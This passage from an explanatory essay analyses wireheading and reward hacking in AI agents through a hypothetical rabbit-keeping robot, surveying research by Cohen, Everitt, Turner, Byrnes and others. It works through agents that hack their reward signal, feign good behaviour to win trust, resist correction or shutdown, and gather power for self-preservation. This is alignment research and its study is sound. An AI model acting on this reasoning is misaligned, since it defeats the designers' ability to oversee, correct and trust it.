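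Cohen also makes an exception for some agents that plan with a world model. If the designers give such an agent its reward function directly, it doesn't need to learn a model of the function, and it won't try to change something it doesn't represent as changeable. He expects it to interfere with the function's inputs instead, as the keeper does when it plays a film to the camera.

Cohen estimates at least a 39 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe, given that someone builds AGI by 2070, based on these assumptions and his guesses about regulation. He calls the estimate optimistic because he adds up the probabilities of the routes to survival as if they never overlapped, which gives 61 per cent. Only 10 points of that come from the possibility that every dangerously advanced agent breaks at least one assumption. The probabilities are personal judgements. They apply only to AI capable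 of taking over the world, and he doesn't expect merely human-level AI to pose this risk directly.

### Would the hacked agent be dangerous or merely useless?

On one view, motivation hacking is an expensive nuisance, because an agent that gives itself the maximum reward might stop working. The keeper would stand idle in the barn, the rabbits would go hungry, and a technician would eventually come to repair it.

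The learning rule offers some support for this. After the hack, the keeper receives 100 a day whatever it does, so the learned value of every state it visits moves towards 100 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 10,000. Its stored values stop favouring any action over another. A keeper that relied entirely on stored values would have no particular reason to resist the technician, because it has never experienced a repair and so has no low value stored for one.

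A keeper that also forecasts outcomes can predict that the technician will restore the old rule, which would cut the value of its future from 10,000 to 100, so it has a strong reason to prevent that. Ring and Orseau compare their reward-seeking agent's use of the delusion box with human drug use, but point out that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world. The pauses in the ecstasy implant would also let its owner plan. Whether bliss stops an agent from planning therefore depends on how the agent builds its hack.

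Herd and colleagues expect a capable reward learner to build the hack carefully, because an agent that rationally sets out to maximise its future reward will probably keep its ability to survive for as long as possible. They add that the only certain way to avoid human interference is to eliminate humans, so even a wireheading superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence.

Ring and Orseau give a more formal reason to expect self-preservation. They consider a reward seeker that can set its own reward to the maximum, in an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. The agent gets the maximum reward at every step unless the environment replaces its code with a simpleton's, in which case the reward falls to 0. Maximising reward then amounts to preserving its code, so the best reward seeker behaves exactly like the best agent built only to survive. They derive this for a special case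 with two possible programs and argue informally that it holds more widely.

Self-preservation doesn't have to involve violence, though. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways their goal-seeking agent might reach safety. To get from self-preservation to extermination, Herd and colleagues must also assume that eliminating people would be feasible and less risky than the alternatives. It might well be the riskiest option for an agent only slightly more capable than its owners.

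A popular account in The Decoder of the 2022 argument explains why a far more capable agent might not settle for hiding. In its example, the agent gets its reward from a camera that reads a number. More energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human will damage the camera, so the agent would compete with people for all the energy on Earth. Additional energy would eventually add very little safety, but an agent with no other use for it would still take it. This part of the argument depends on the agent having no competing goals, which is doubtful for a brain-like agent that has learned to value many things.

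### What the agent does before the hack

Even if bliss did end all planning, the keeper could still plan while preparing the hack. Suppose a careless hack takes 10 days to prepare and yields a reward of 100 a day for 30 days, until the technician arrives and the reward stops for good. It is worth about 2,354, compared with 9,044 for a permanent hack that also takes 10 days. The keeper would therefore do better with a permanent hack even if it took 143 days to prepare. It could use the extra time to copy itself to other computers or lock the technician out.

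The keeper might also have a reason to wait and behave well. If an immediate attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, it is worth 4,522. If a month of honest care would win the designers' trust and raise the chance to 90 per cent, waiting is worth about 6,047, including the reward for the month's work. During that month, the designers would see the keeper look after its rabbits perfectly.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes this argument about AI in general. It compares a reward-driven agent to a grizzly bear that realises it can simply take the fish. Because operators might notice the tampering, an agent that might tamper later has reasons to preserve itself, deceive people and gather power now. The paper also points out that a trained agent keeps acting to get the rewards it learned to anticipate, even if no rewards arrive after deployment. Disconnecting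 the reward computer after training might therefore leave the motive in place.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a more recent restatement, argues that an agent would also try to influence the people who set and enforce its goals. If they stand between the agent and its objective, it has an incentive to change how they enforce their decisions. The paper describes this incentive as formally derived, but it relies on earlier results, including those of Everitt and colleagues, which apply only to some agent designs.

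How much harm the preparation could do depends on the agent's abilities. If a keeper discovers how to overwrite its signal before it understands what technicians do, it may choose the careless hack, and its designers would then find the fault while it was easy to fix. They may never get that warning if the keeper comes to understand both at once. The argument for danger is therefore strongest for agents that become capable planners before their first opportunity to hack.

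*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar dependence on capability in agents that maximise a faulty stand-in for the true reward. In its analysis, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want. An agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can follow an imperfect stand-in and still improve on present performance. The result concerns a badly chosen reward rather than a seized one, so it supports limits on capability only by analogy.

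### Short horizons

If the keeper cared only about the next 10 days, the hack would be worth nothing to it, because all 10 would pass before the first stolen reward arrived. This protection is fragile, because if the keeper cared about the next 11 days, it would do better by hacking whenever the chance of success was above about 12 per cent. Designers who rely on a short horizon need to know how quickly the agent could carry out a hack, and a more capable agent might find a faster way.

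Cohen considers a short horizon one of the more promising ways to avoid the problem, because it undermines the fourth assumption. A one-day experiment takes up a tenth of all the time that a keeper with a 10-day horizon cares about. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes BoMAI (boxed myopic AI), a design that combines a short horizon with physical confinement. The agent and a human operator stay sealed in together for one episode, and the agent cares only about reward within that episode. Cohen would add tripwires that end the episode if anything threatens the seal. The agent then has no use for influence over the outside world, because that influence can't bring it any reward before the episode ends.

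The design is still far from usable. Its algorithm needs far too much computation to run. Cohen thinks the sealing would quite likely work but would be very hard to set up, and he doesn't expect many developers to do it unless regulations require it. A short horizon also makes an agent less useful. A keeper that cares only about the next 10 days has no reason to store hay for the winter, and many people and companies will want AI that plans much further ahead.

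Brain-like learning could weaken the protection further. If means become rewarding in themselves, as Herd and colleagues claim, each step towards a distant hack could be immediately rewarding. A keeper that had come to find gaining access to new computers rewarding might reach the reward computer over several months without ever planning more than 10 days ahead.

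## The view that judging plans by present goals prevents it

The reward-maximising keeper chose the hack because it added up the reward it would receive. It could instead predict what each plan does to the rabbits and score that prediction by its present goals. An agent that chooses this way rejects motivation hacking, because the hack leaves its present goals unmet. This holds even if the agent knows that the hacked signal would read 100 a day, because its present goals concern the rabbits and not the signal.

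Suppose that a day on which the rabbits eat counts as 1, any other day counts as 0, and the daily discount factor is still 0.99. The keeper would spend 10 days breaking into the reward computer and then stand idle, so nobody would tend the rabbits at any point:

care = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100

hack = 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0

A better chance of success no longer makes the hack more attractive. If a failed attempt sends the keeper back to its duties after 10 days, failure is worth 0.99¹⁰ × 100, or about 90. The keeper therefore prefers a failed attempt to a successful one, and prefers making no attempt to either.

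### From Eurisko to a general claim

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, describes a goal system in which an action is desirable only to the extent that the agent expects it to cause something it already wants. In his example, an AI values a loud noise at 100. Having seen lightning and thunder, it thinks there is a 76 per cent chance that flashing its monitor will cause the noise, so flashing is worth 76 before costs. After two silent flashes, its confidence that flashes cause noise falls from 80 per cent to about 1 per cent, and it stops. Flashing never acquires value of its own, unlike money or stamps, which do acquire such value for people in Herd and colleagues' account. In such a system, an edit to the agent's goals would be desirable only to the extent that the agent expected it to help achieve the goals it had before the edit.

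Yudkowsky gives Eurisko as a real case of a system exploiting its own scoring. Eurisko was a program from the early 1980s that invented its own problem-solving rules and rated their worth. One rule reached nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Eurisko's creator, Douglas Lenat, responded by putting a small part of the code where the program couldn't modify it. Yudkowsky thinks this would probably work for any AI in its early stages but not in the long term. He expects a moderately mature AI to recognise that exploiting its own scoring would have bad consequences, if it looks far enough ahead.

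Omohundro (2008) generalized the idea, predicting that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, which score how well things are going by the system's own standards. Tomasik (2014) argues informally that an agent smart enough to wirehead may also be smart enough to see that doing so would defeat its current values. He calls the argument speculative and says that experience with real AIs may prove it wrong. Yampolskiy knew that many people expected capable self-improving agents to decline to wirehead, but he was not persuaded, and his review found no convincing countermeasure to wireheading.

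### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when Omohundro's prediction holds. In the paper's model, the agent does something in the world at each step and chooses the utility function it will have at the next. It can choose any utility function in the model at any time, without penalty. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, but if an agent declines to modify itself even when it is this easy, the fewer opportunities a less capable agent has should matter less.

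A utility function here gives a score between 0 and 1 to everything that has happened so far. Write u₁ for the function the agent has on day 1, u₂ for the one it chooses for day 2, and so on. A *hedonistic* agent scores each day with the function it will have afterwards, so it maximises the expected value of

u₂(day 1) + γu₃(day 2) + γ²u₄(day 3) + …

An *ignorant* agent and a *realistic* agent both score every day with the function they have now:

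u₁(day 1) + γu₁(day 2) + γ²u₁(day 3) + …

The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep choosing actions as it does today, however it modifies itself, while the realistic agent predicts that changing its utility function will change its later behaviour.

Suppose the rabbits skip half their meals, so honest care scores 0.5 a day. The keeper can carry hay today and either keep its utility function or replace it with one that gives 1 whatever happens. If it replaces the function, it will stand idle from tomorrow.

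| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of installing the new one | Main risk, according to Everitt, Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 50 | 100 | It cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 | It damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | 50 | 0.5 | It resists modification |

Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For the hedonistic agent, always choosing the function that gives 1 is at least as good as any other plan. It is not always better, because a keeper that already scored 1 every day would gain nothing. The result holds whether or not the agent foresees how its behaviour will change.

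The ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification, so it has no reason either to hack itself or to avoid a change that would ruin its work. If it happened to choose the plan with the new function, the rabbits would go hungry.

The realistic agent may still modify itself, for example by adopting faster code that behaves the same way, but every later version will choose actions as good as the original's, judged by the original utility function. For the proof, suppose the current version acts optimally and is considering a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, so this successor has a lower expected score than one that acts well after every observation. The current version therefore won't choose it, and the same reasoning applies to each later version.

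Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal plan avoids self-modification, which offers little reassurance because it is also true of the ignorant agent. Everitt, Filan and colleagues show that *every* optimal plan of a realistic agent is safe in this sense, however the agent breaks ties. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent can reach by following its own choices.

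The proof for the realistic agent relies on an assumption called modification independence. The utility function must score what happens in the world without regard to whether the agent has edited itself, and the agent's predictions of its observations must not depend on its edits either. The keeper would violate the second condition if technicians read its code every evening and treated it differently depending on what they found. The model also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would modify it. A keeper that doesn't know what a certain cable does could disconnect its own goals by unplugging the cable while tidying up, however carefully it scores its plans.

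Everitt, Filan and colleagues concede that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly tautological, because they measure performance by what the agent maximises. The result is useful mainly for the two requirements it identifies. An agent has to foresee how self-modification would change its behaviour and judge the outcome with its current utility function. Omohundro's prediction can fail if either is missing.

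Even then, the agent protects only the utility function it has. In one example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1. A realistic version refuses, because its future self would stop trying to win. But this agent's utility function is the last reward it received. It could keep that function and still alter the chess program to give high rewards without any wins, which the theorem doesn't rule out. Similarly, a rabbit keeper whose present goal is "a high reward signal" can judge the hack by that goal and approve of it.

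### Scoring the future with the current reward function

A design that Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation addresses this gap. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Write R₁ for the reward function running now, R₂ for the one that will be running at the next step, and s₁, s₂ and so on for the states of the world. Leaving out discounting, the two kinds of agent add up different sums:

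standard learner = R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + …

current-function agent = R₁(s₁) + R₁(s₂) + R₁(s₃) + …

The standard learner can raise its sum by changing R₂ and R₃. The current-function agent can't, because those functions don't appear in its sum and it is too late to change R₁. A keeper built this way scores imagined futures with the designers' present rule. A future with idle days and unfed rabbits scores nothing, whatever reward the reward computer would be giving by then. But if the rule's only input is a camera feed, an imagined future in which the camera is shown a film of rabbits can still score well, so a separate defence against false inputs is needed.

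The agent still has to predict how it will act once its reward function has changed. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that consider such changes from agents that ignore them. A considering agent is the same as the realistic agent of the 2016 paper. An ignoring agent plans as if it will always follow its present reward function, although it will actually follow whatever function it has at the time, which makes it very similar to the ignorant agent.

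They work out what an ideal agent of each kind would do in the grid of rocks and diamonds, where the reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits the user. The considering agent would avoid both the user and the squares that change its rewards, and would collect rocks. It wouldn't hack itself, but it also wouldn't let anyone fix the mistake. The ignoring agent would neither seek out nor avoid a change to its rewards, so it would get the correction and collect diamonds as the designers intended.

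These conclusions depend on assumptions that Everitt and colleagues say may not fully hold in practice:

- The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the keeper's neighbour could read its code, the keeper might give itself a fondness for goats to win the neighbour's cooperation.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the keeper might edit it to see how the designers react and learn something useful.
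- The reward function scores states of the world and takes no account of which reward function is installed.

Under all three assumptions, the only reason a considering agent can have to influence its future reward function is to preserve it. An ignoring agent has no reason to influence it at all, and this holds even without the assumption about information.

### An agent that won't be corrected

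A considering agent has the same reason to resist a repair as a hack, because after either one it will stop pursuing its present goals. Suppose the keeper still has the faulty trough rule, under which goats that empty the trough earn it 1 a day. The designers want to install the camera rule, which would make it feed rabbits that eat only half their meals. By the trough rule, its future is worth 100 if it keeps the goats and 50 if it accepts the correction. It would therefore do better to block the designers, even if it earned nothing for 68 days while doing so.

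Everitt, Filan and colleagues list two related problems. Designers might let an agent's utility function change as it learns what people want, but a realistic agent would prefer to become one that doesn't learn. Designers also often make agents explore by trying apparently inferior actions, so that they don't get stuck with a wrong picture of the world, but a realistic agent may remove this habit because each experiment lowers its expected score.

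An agent that judges plans by its present goals might also disable ordinary reward learning. A passage quoted in *Re: FAI and SSSM*, an old mailing-list message, predicts that a simple agent driven by reinforcement would "almost instantly short out" once it could modify itself. The agent would delete the system that reinforces its goals, because that system could only make its current goals less likely to succeed. The message replies that this may assume a fragile kind of reinforcement learning with no simulation model. But *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* expects that planners with a world model would also, by default, sabotage the process if reward kept editing their desires.

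Designers can avoid much of this resistance by building an ignoring agent, but Everitt and Hutter note that such an agent won't protect its reward function from hackers or take care to preserve it while improving itself. Correcting the agent also doesn't necessarily correct what it has built. If the goat-loving keeper had made smaller robots to herd goats to the trough, the robots would keep herding after the designers had fixed the keeper. The better design therefore depends on whether the designers worry more about accidents and intruders or about their own mistakes. Their own mistakes seem more likely when the reward function is as hard to write as "look after the rabbits".

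### What full prediction costs

Herd and colleagues agree that the argument from present goals seems valid in the abstract, but they don't find it entirely compelling as a solution. They doubt it would be practical for an agent to evaluate everything this way, since people seem to do so for only some of their decisions.

Forecasting is least practical for choosing thoughts. Suppose the keeper weighs 20 possible thoughts before choosing each one, and each forecast of where a thought would lead takes a second. A chain of 30 thoughts would then take 10 minutes. The forecasts would also be hard to make. To predict what it would gain by working out why the rabbits left their hay, the keeper would have to do much of that reasoning.

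An agent loses this protection wherever it uses stored values to save time. The keeper's stored value of 9 for "carrying hay" summarizes past reward and doesn't describe a future that the present rule could score. Everitt and Hutter say that model-free agents seem to offer no way to separate prediction from evaluation, but they leave open whether anyone could find one. If a model-free keeper once raised its signal by accident, it would store a high value for whatever it had just done and tend to do it again.

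### Present values that favour the hack

Even full prediction may not prevent the hack, because an agent's present values could include a liking for it. Herd and colleagues describe a general liking for new, easy sources of pleasure. That liking is part of a person's current motivation system, so someone who accurately pictured life with the ecstasy implant might still score it highly. The same could happen with a keeper that had learned to like new sources of reward.

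This would change the decision only if the liking were strong enough. Suppose the keeper gives 1 to each day with well-fed rabbits and w to each day with a new, easy source of reward. A hack that takes 10 days and is certain to work is now worth about 90w, so it beats honest care only if w is above about 1.1. If w is 0.2, the hack scores 18 and honest care scores 100. The keeper would have to like easy reward more than it likes its actual work, which is possible but not certain for an agent that learned both from reward.

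The formal results don't exclude this case, because the theorem about realistic agents implies that an agent protects whatever utility function it starts with. The argument works best for an agent with fixed goals about the world. Herd and colleagues note that designers could give a reinforcement learner fixed goals too, but they would give up the brain's way of forming new goals by association.

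### Cheap thoughts and carefully checked actions

Herd and colleagues suggest a hybrid to reduce the computation needed. The agent would choose its thoughts using stored values but fully predict the results of its actions, including hacking its own motivation system. The keeper could daydream freely about the reward computer. But before picking up a screwdriver to tamper with it, the keeper would have to predict a barn full of hungry rabbits, and the plan would score 0.

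This works if hacking requires something that the design counts as an action. But software can change itself without any physical movement. If the keeper could alter its values by an internal command, and the design treated internal commands as thoughts, the hack would only have to *feel* promising to go ahead. The chapter sketches the hybrid in one sentence and doesn't address this case.

The designers could close the most obvious gap by counting any operation that writes to the motivation system as an action. The keeper would then have to forecast the results of the internal command, as it would for the screwdriver. Yudkowsky proposed a similar check in 2001, in which the AI treats any change that explicitly refers to its goal system as possibly problematic.

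Slower routes would be harder to catch. Herd and colleagues observe that an agent could change its representations by directing its own learning and attention. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a planner that runs through an imaginary scenario, finds that its estimates of value disagree, and adjusts one to match the other. A keeper that repeatedly imagined easy reward might end up with different values, even though no single thought referred to its goal system. This would be motivation drift if the keeper had no aim in doing it, but if it did so *in order to* make its goals easier to satisfy, it would be hacking itself, and the hybrid would not stop it. Checking every thought that might shift a value would prevent this, but almost any thought an agent learns from might do so, and the designers would again need full prediction.

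Thoughts chosen with little computation also determine what information the careful check uses. Suppose the keeper has learned that thinking about hungry rabbits is unpleasant, and its stored values steer it away from such thoughts. Its forecast of the hack might then leave out the rabbits. It would still judge the plan by its present goals, as the argument requires, but its prediction would omit the main reason to refuse.

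## The view that brain-like agents want reward only in part

Byrnes thinks a brain-like agent falls between a reward maximiser, which scores plans by the reward it expects, and an agent with fixed goals, which scores plans by those goals. The brain-like agent scores plans by the values it has learned so far. Past reward shaped those values, but they can differ from the reward the agent expects in future, even if the agent knows about the mismatch.

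Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive from a strong one. An agent with the weak drive wants a higher reward signal, other things being equal, while an agent with the strong drive would do anything to get it. He expects brain-like agents to have the weak drive by default and probably not the strong one. He thinks almost all people are like this, if wanting reward is roughly the same as wanting to feel good. People like feeling good, but they generally care at least a little about other things too.

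### How reward itself could become a want

Before the rabbit keeper wants a high reward signal, its world model has to contain a concept of the signal, because an agent can only value concepts it has. Credit assignment then has to attach value to that concept.

Byrnes says that, to a first approximation, the credit goes to whatever thought is active at the time. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares the process to a little demon that edits an agent's desires whenever they disagree with the reward. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it follows rules of thumb and makes mistakes. Byrnes retells a story by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and mistook the onset of flu for love.

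Byrnes considers the strong drive, where an agent cares about nothing but reward, trivial to avoid, because credit assignment only has to have given value to something else at least once. But an agent without the strong drive could still behave as if it had it. For example, a keeper could care slightly about rabbits and still choose the hack every time. The weak drive is much harder to avoid, because an agent that understands itself will sometimes be thinking about its reward when the reward arrives.

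The value that the concept of reward gains depends partly on timing. Suppose a stranger punches someone in the back while they are walking down the street thinking about a television programme. If the credit went to the thought active at that instant, the person would expect back pain whenever they remembered the programme. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly avoids this by turning attention to the pain before it assigns credit. The keeper sees rabbits eating just before the signal rises, so "rabbits eating" is better placed to get the credit than the signal is. A keeper whose attention jumped to the signal at that moment would be less protected against coming to value the signal itself.

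The information each value predictor receives also matters. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock, and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the brain's predictor of nausea may receive information about taste but not sound. If the keeper's value predictor received pictures of the yard and nothing about the reward computer, the concept of the signal couldn't gain value. But after one successful hack, the keeper could come to value something else, such as the sight of a screwdriver.

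Finally, the first good predictor of a reward tends to keep the credit for it. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives the example of a child who learns that eating candy predicts a reward, and learns years later that certain brain signals predict it too. By then the child already predicts the reward correctly, so there is no prediction error and the brain signals gain no value. Byrnes relates this to blocking, an effect seen in conditioning experiments.

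### An example with two features

The effect of learning order is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the keeper's value predictor uses two features. "Rabbits fed" is 1 if the rabbits have eaten and 0 if they haven't. "Reward signal" is whatever the signal reads, which is 1 on an honest day and 100 on a hacked day. The keeper scores a day as:

score = w₁ × (rabbits fed) + w₂ × (reward signal)

Both weights start at 0. After each day, the keeper compares the reward it received with its score and changes each weight by:

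change = 0.1 × (reward − score) × feature ÷ (sum of both features squared)

The division keeps a reading of 100 from causing an enormous change.

If the keeper learns about both features together, their weights rise equally, because both features are 1 on every honest day. On the first day the error is 1, so each weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.05. The weights keep rising until they reach 0.5 each, when the score matches the reward. A hacked day with hungry rabbits then scores 0.5 × 100 = 50, compared with 1 for an honest day, so the keeper prefers the hack before it has ever tried one.

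Suppose the keeper learns about feeding rabbits long before it learns that it has a reward signal. The first weight rises to 1. The score is already correct when the second feature appears, so the second weight stays at 0. A hacked day therefore scores 0, although the keeper's world model correctly predicts a signal of 100.

This changes after the keeper experiences the hack directly once. It scores that day at 0 but receives 100, so the second weight rises by 0.1 × 100 × 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1. The keeper then scores the next hacked day at 10, compared with 1.1 for an honest day.

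| What has happened | Weight of "rabbits fed" | Weight of "reward signal" | Score of an honest day | Score of a hacked day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keeper learned both features together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 |
| It learned "rabbits fed" first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It then hacked its reward once | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 10 |
| It then spent many honest days | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 5 |

The last row shows that stopping only partly undoes the damage. An honest day now scores slightly too high, so both weights fall by the same amount until they add up to 1. This makes the hack half as attractive, but still much more attractive than honest work.

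The keeper can also lose its protection without ever hacking, because the reward signal predicts reward perfectly and whether the rabbits are fed may not. Suppose the weight on fed rabbits is 1 and the weight on the signal is 0. If the camera fogs up for a day, the rabbits eat but the signal stays at 0, and the weight on fed rabbits falls to 0.9. On the next honest day the score is too low, so the correction raises both weights. After two honest days, a hacked day scores 0.95 and an honest one 0.92.

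These results depend on how the keeper represents the size of a reward. If the second feature recorded only whether the signal was high, a keeper with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would score a hacked day at 0.5 and an honest day at 1, so it would like a high signal but wouldn't let the rabbits go hungry to get one. With the numerical feature, a keeper with the same weights hacks. So a drive that is weak in Byrnes's sense may still determine what an agent does if the agent can make the reward large enough.

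### Reading about cocaine and taking it

Byrnes uses cocaine to illustrate the difference between expecting a reward and wanting it. He has never taken the drug and feels mostly neutral about the thought of taking it, even though he is confident that it would give him very intense feelings. Credit assignment apparently responds much more strongly to direct experience than to hearsay or neuroscience papers. He thinks this is why people become addicted by using cocaine rather than by reading about it.

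A keeper with weights of 1 and 0 is in the same position before its first hack. For a keeper with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, reading would be enough, because the hack becomes attractive as soon as its world model predicts a signal of 100. People also first use a drug before they have any direct experience of it, so curiosity, friends or a general liking for new pleasures must sometimes be enough to make them try it. The example therefore shows that an agent can know about a large reward without wanting it, but it doesn't show that knowledge alone never leads to the first hack.

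Byrnes applies the same reasoning to a robot whose owner delivers reward by remote control. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* advises against such a design but says that the robot might or might not want to grab the remote. The robot could come to value the task, the button or the signal that the button sends. Byrnes thinks an agent that gets reward whenever someone presses a big red button will probably want to control the button, but won't necessarily want to open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind it, even if it understands the wiring. If it short-circuited the wire once, though, it would probably want to do it again.

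### Choosing thoughts to change values

If credit goes to the active thought, an agent can influence what it comes to want by choosing what to think about. Byrnes doubts that the brain allows direct control over this. He once cried when his boss yelled at him, although he badly wanted not to. But people have some indirect control, since they can summon a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. He thinks someone who hated a thing and wanted to like it could probably succeed by thinking the right thoughts at the right time, though this would take planning and self-knowledge.

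The rabbit keeper could do this without touching its reward computer. Suppose its weights are 1 and 0, and on an honest day it thinks only about its reward signal when the reward of 1 arrives. "Rabbits fed" is then inactive, so the score is 0 and the error is 1. The second weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × 1 ÷ 1 = 0.1, the same as after a day of hacking. After ten such days it would be about 0.65, and a hacked day would score 65.

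A keeper that cared only about rabbits would have no reason to do this deliberately, but a keeper with some liking for reward might. Byrnes suggests that an agent with a weak wireheading drive might deliberately strengthen that drive in itself. The same technique would let a keeper protect its values by thinking about the rabbits whenever reward arrived.

Byrnes sees a more general pressure towards such manipulation, because the part of the brain that generates thoughts searches for ones that score highly. It can find them by making good plans, but also by producing thoughts that distort the scoring. He therefore presumes that the brain makes this difficult. An artificial agent might find it easier, because it could edit its value predictors directly.

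### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner makes the stronger claim that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't primarily value their reward signal. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. His argument mainly concerns model-free training methods, although he expects similar conclusions for many model-based ones.

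Turner starts from how reward works mechanically. It changes the agent so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's active computations at that moment are mostly about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those. The robot may later learn what the button does, but the reward has never strengthened any thought about getting someone to press it, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button. He adds that a robot that cares about clearing rubbish would refuse to seize it, to protect that goal.

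One objection is that training should produce agents that want reward, because it selects agents that get a lot of it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot's bin is the only red object in the room, training also favours robots that go to red objects. Similarly, people mostly want things other than genetic fitness, even though evolution selected for it.

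Another objection cites theorems that reinforcement learners eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner points out that those theorems assume very thorough exploration. An agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself, and one that explores more cautiously may never try the hack.

Turner is right that calling a number "reward" doesn't make it the agent's goal. His prediction about what agents will value is less certain, because it depends on what they are thinking about during training. In 2022 he argued that an agent wouldn't be thinking about reward early in its training. He withdrew that argument for language models in December 2025, because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning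 won't produce it spontaneously. His reason for withdrawing the argument also applies to a brain-like agent if its designers let it read about reinforcement learning before they train it to feed rabbits.

He also accepts that people care about reward to some extent. He thinks most people would choose having the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza itself over eating the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry.

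### People as poor optimisers of reward

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong in October 2024, asked under what conditions learners do aim at reward. Seth Herd, lead author of the 2018 chapter, answered that Turner's argument doesn't cover the agents that matter most, because capable agents predict the results of their actions, as people do for important decisions. He thinks people do optimise for reward, but badly.

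Herd thinks people judge a plan by imagining a few striking outcomes and roughly averaging the reward they expect from each. Someone might refuse a machine that simulates a lifetime of ideal experiences because they vividly picture the family they would leave behind. That one picture could outweigh many pleasures they imagine only faintly. Herd therefore expects more rational and capable agents to optimise for reward more strictly.

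Herd and Byrnes can both explain why most people refuse, but they disagree about the effect of better forecasting. If Herd is right, a keeper that predicted its future reward more accurately would move towards the hack. Byrnes's view implies that a keeper with weights of 1 and 0 would still score the hack at 0, even if it forecast the signal perfectly. Human behaviour doesn't clearly support Herd, because many intelligent people knowingly put other things ahead of their own pleasure, though he could reply that even they are poor forecasters.

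Herd doesn't conclude that every such agent will hack itself. A lasting hack would take a lot of planning, and the agent's other motivations, such as concern for people, would affect its choices along the way.

### General learners and varied training

*When is reward ever the optimization target* also reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. In Gwern's main example, the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A simple network trained by a model-free method learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the rewards are swapped. A network with a memory, trained the same way but given its history of rewards, learns something more general. After a swap, it chooses wrongly a few times, perhaps five, and then changes levers without further training.

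The example shows that model-free training can produce an agent that works out where reward is and goes there. It is weaker evidence about hacking, because the network only ever received reward from levers. Its behaviour is the same whether it looks for the lever that gives reward or would accept a high reward number from any source.

Varied training might push an agent towards the more general aim. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical toy model to compare reasoning about reward with behaviour that earns reward without thought of it. In the model, reasoning about reward can dominate after training even if it is very rare at first, provided the tasks are diverse enough. A comment on the paper notes that this depends on what the agent learns in one setting transferring to others.

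The keeper example gives a similar result. Suppose the keeper has nine chores, each with its own feature, and learns about them and the reward signal together. Each chore's feature gains credit only on days when the keeper does that chore, while "reward signal" gains credit every day, so the signal's weight settles at 0.9 and each chore's at 0.1. Learning about rabbits first now helps less. If the keeper then learns about its reward signal and later takes up beekeeping alongside the rabbits, the signal's weight settles at one third, and a hacked day would score about 33.

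*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) gives more weight to an agent's starting point. In its "rich-get-richer" dynamics, the strategies an agent explores first can strongly affect what it finally learns. An agent that starts out attached to its tasks might therefore never explore reward-seeking enough for it to take over. These models are simplified, and none shows which effect would be stronger in a brain-like agent.

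### What the disagreement is about

Part of the dispute comes from using "reward" for two different things. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on whatever plays the role of reward in people. It should be simple enough to be an innate signal that drives learning, but also something of basic value that a person tries to achieve. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) makes a related distinction between success metrics and target states. After its training ends, an agent only acts on what it has learned, whereas people keep learning while they act. A brain-like rabbit keeper could therefore aim to keep its rabbits fed today while reward gradually changes what it will aim for next year.

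Byrnes, Turner, Herd and Gwern all accept that reward shapes what agents do and that some agents could come to seek reward itself. They disagree about what an agent would do if it understood its reward signal and could raise it, but had never done so. Byrnes thinks the agent's choice depends on how much value credit assignment has already given to the concept of reward. Turner expects task-related values to usually guide the choice. Herd expects the agent to shift towards seeking reward as it gets better at forecasting, and Gwern's argument implies a similar shift as learners become more general.

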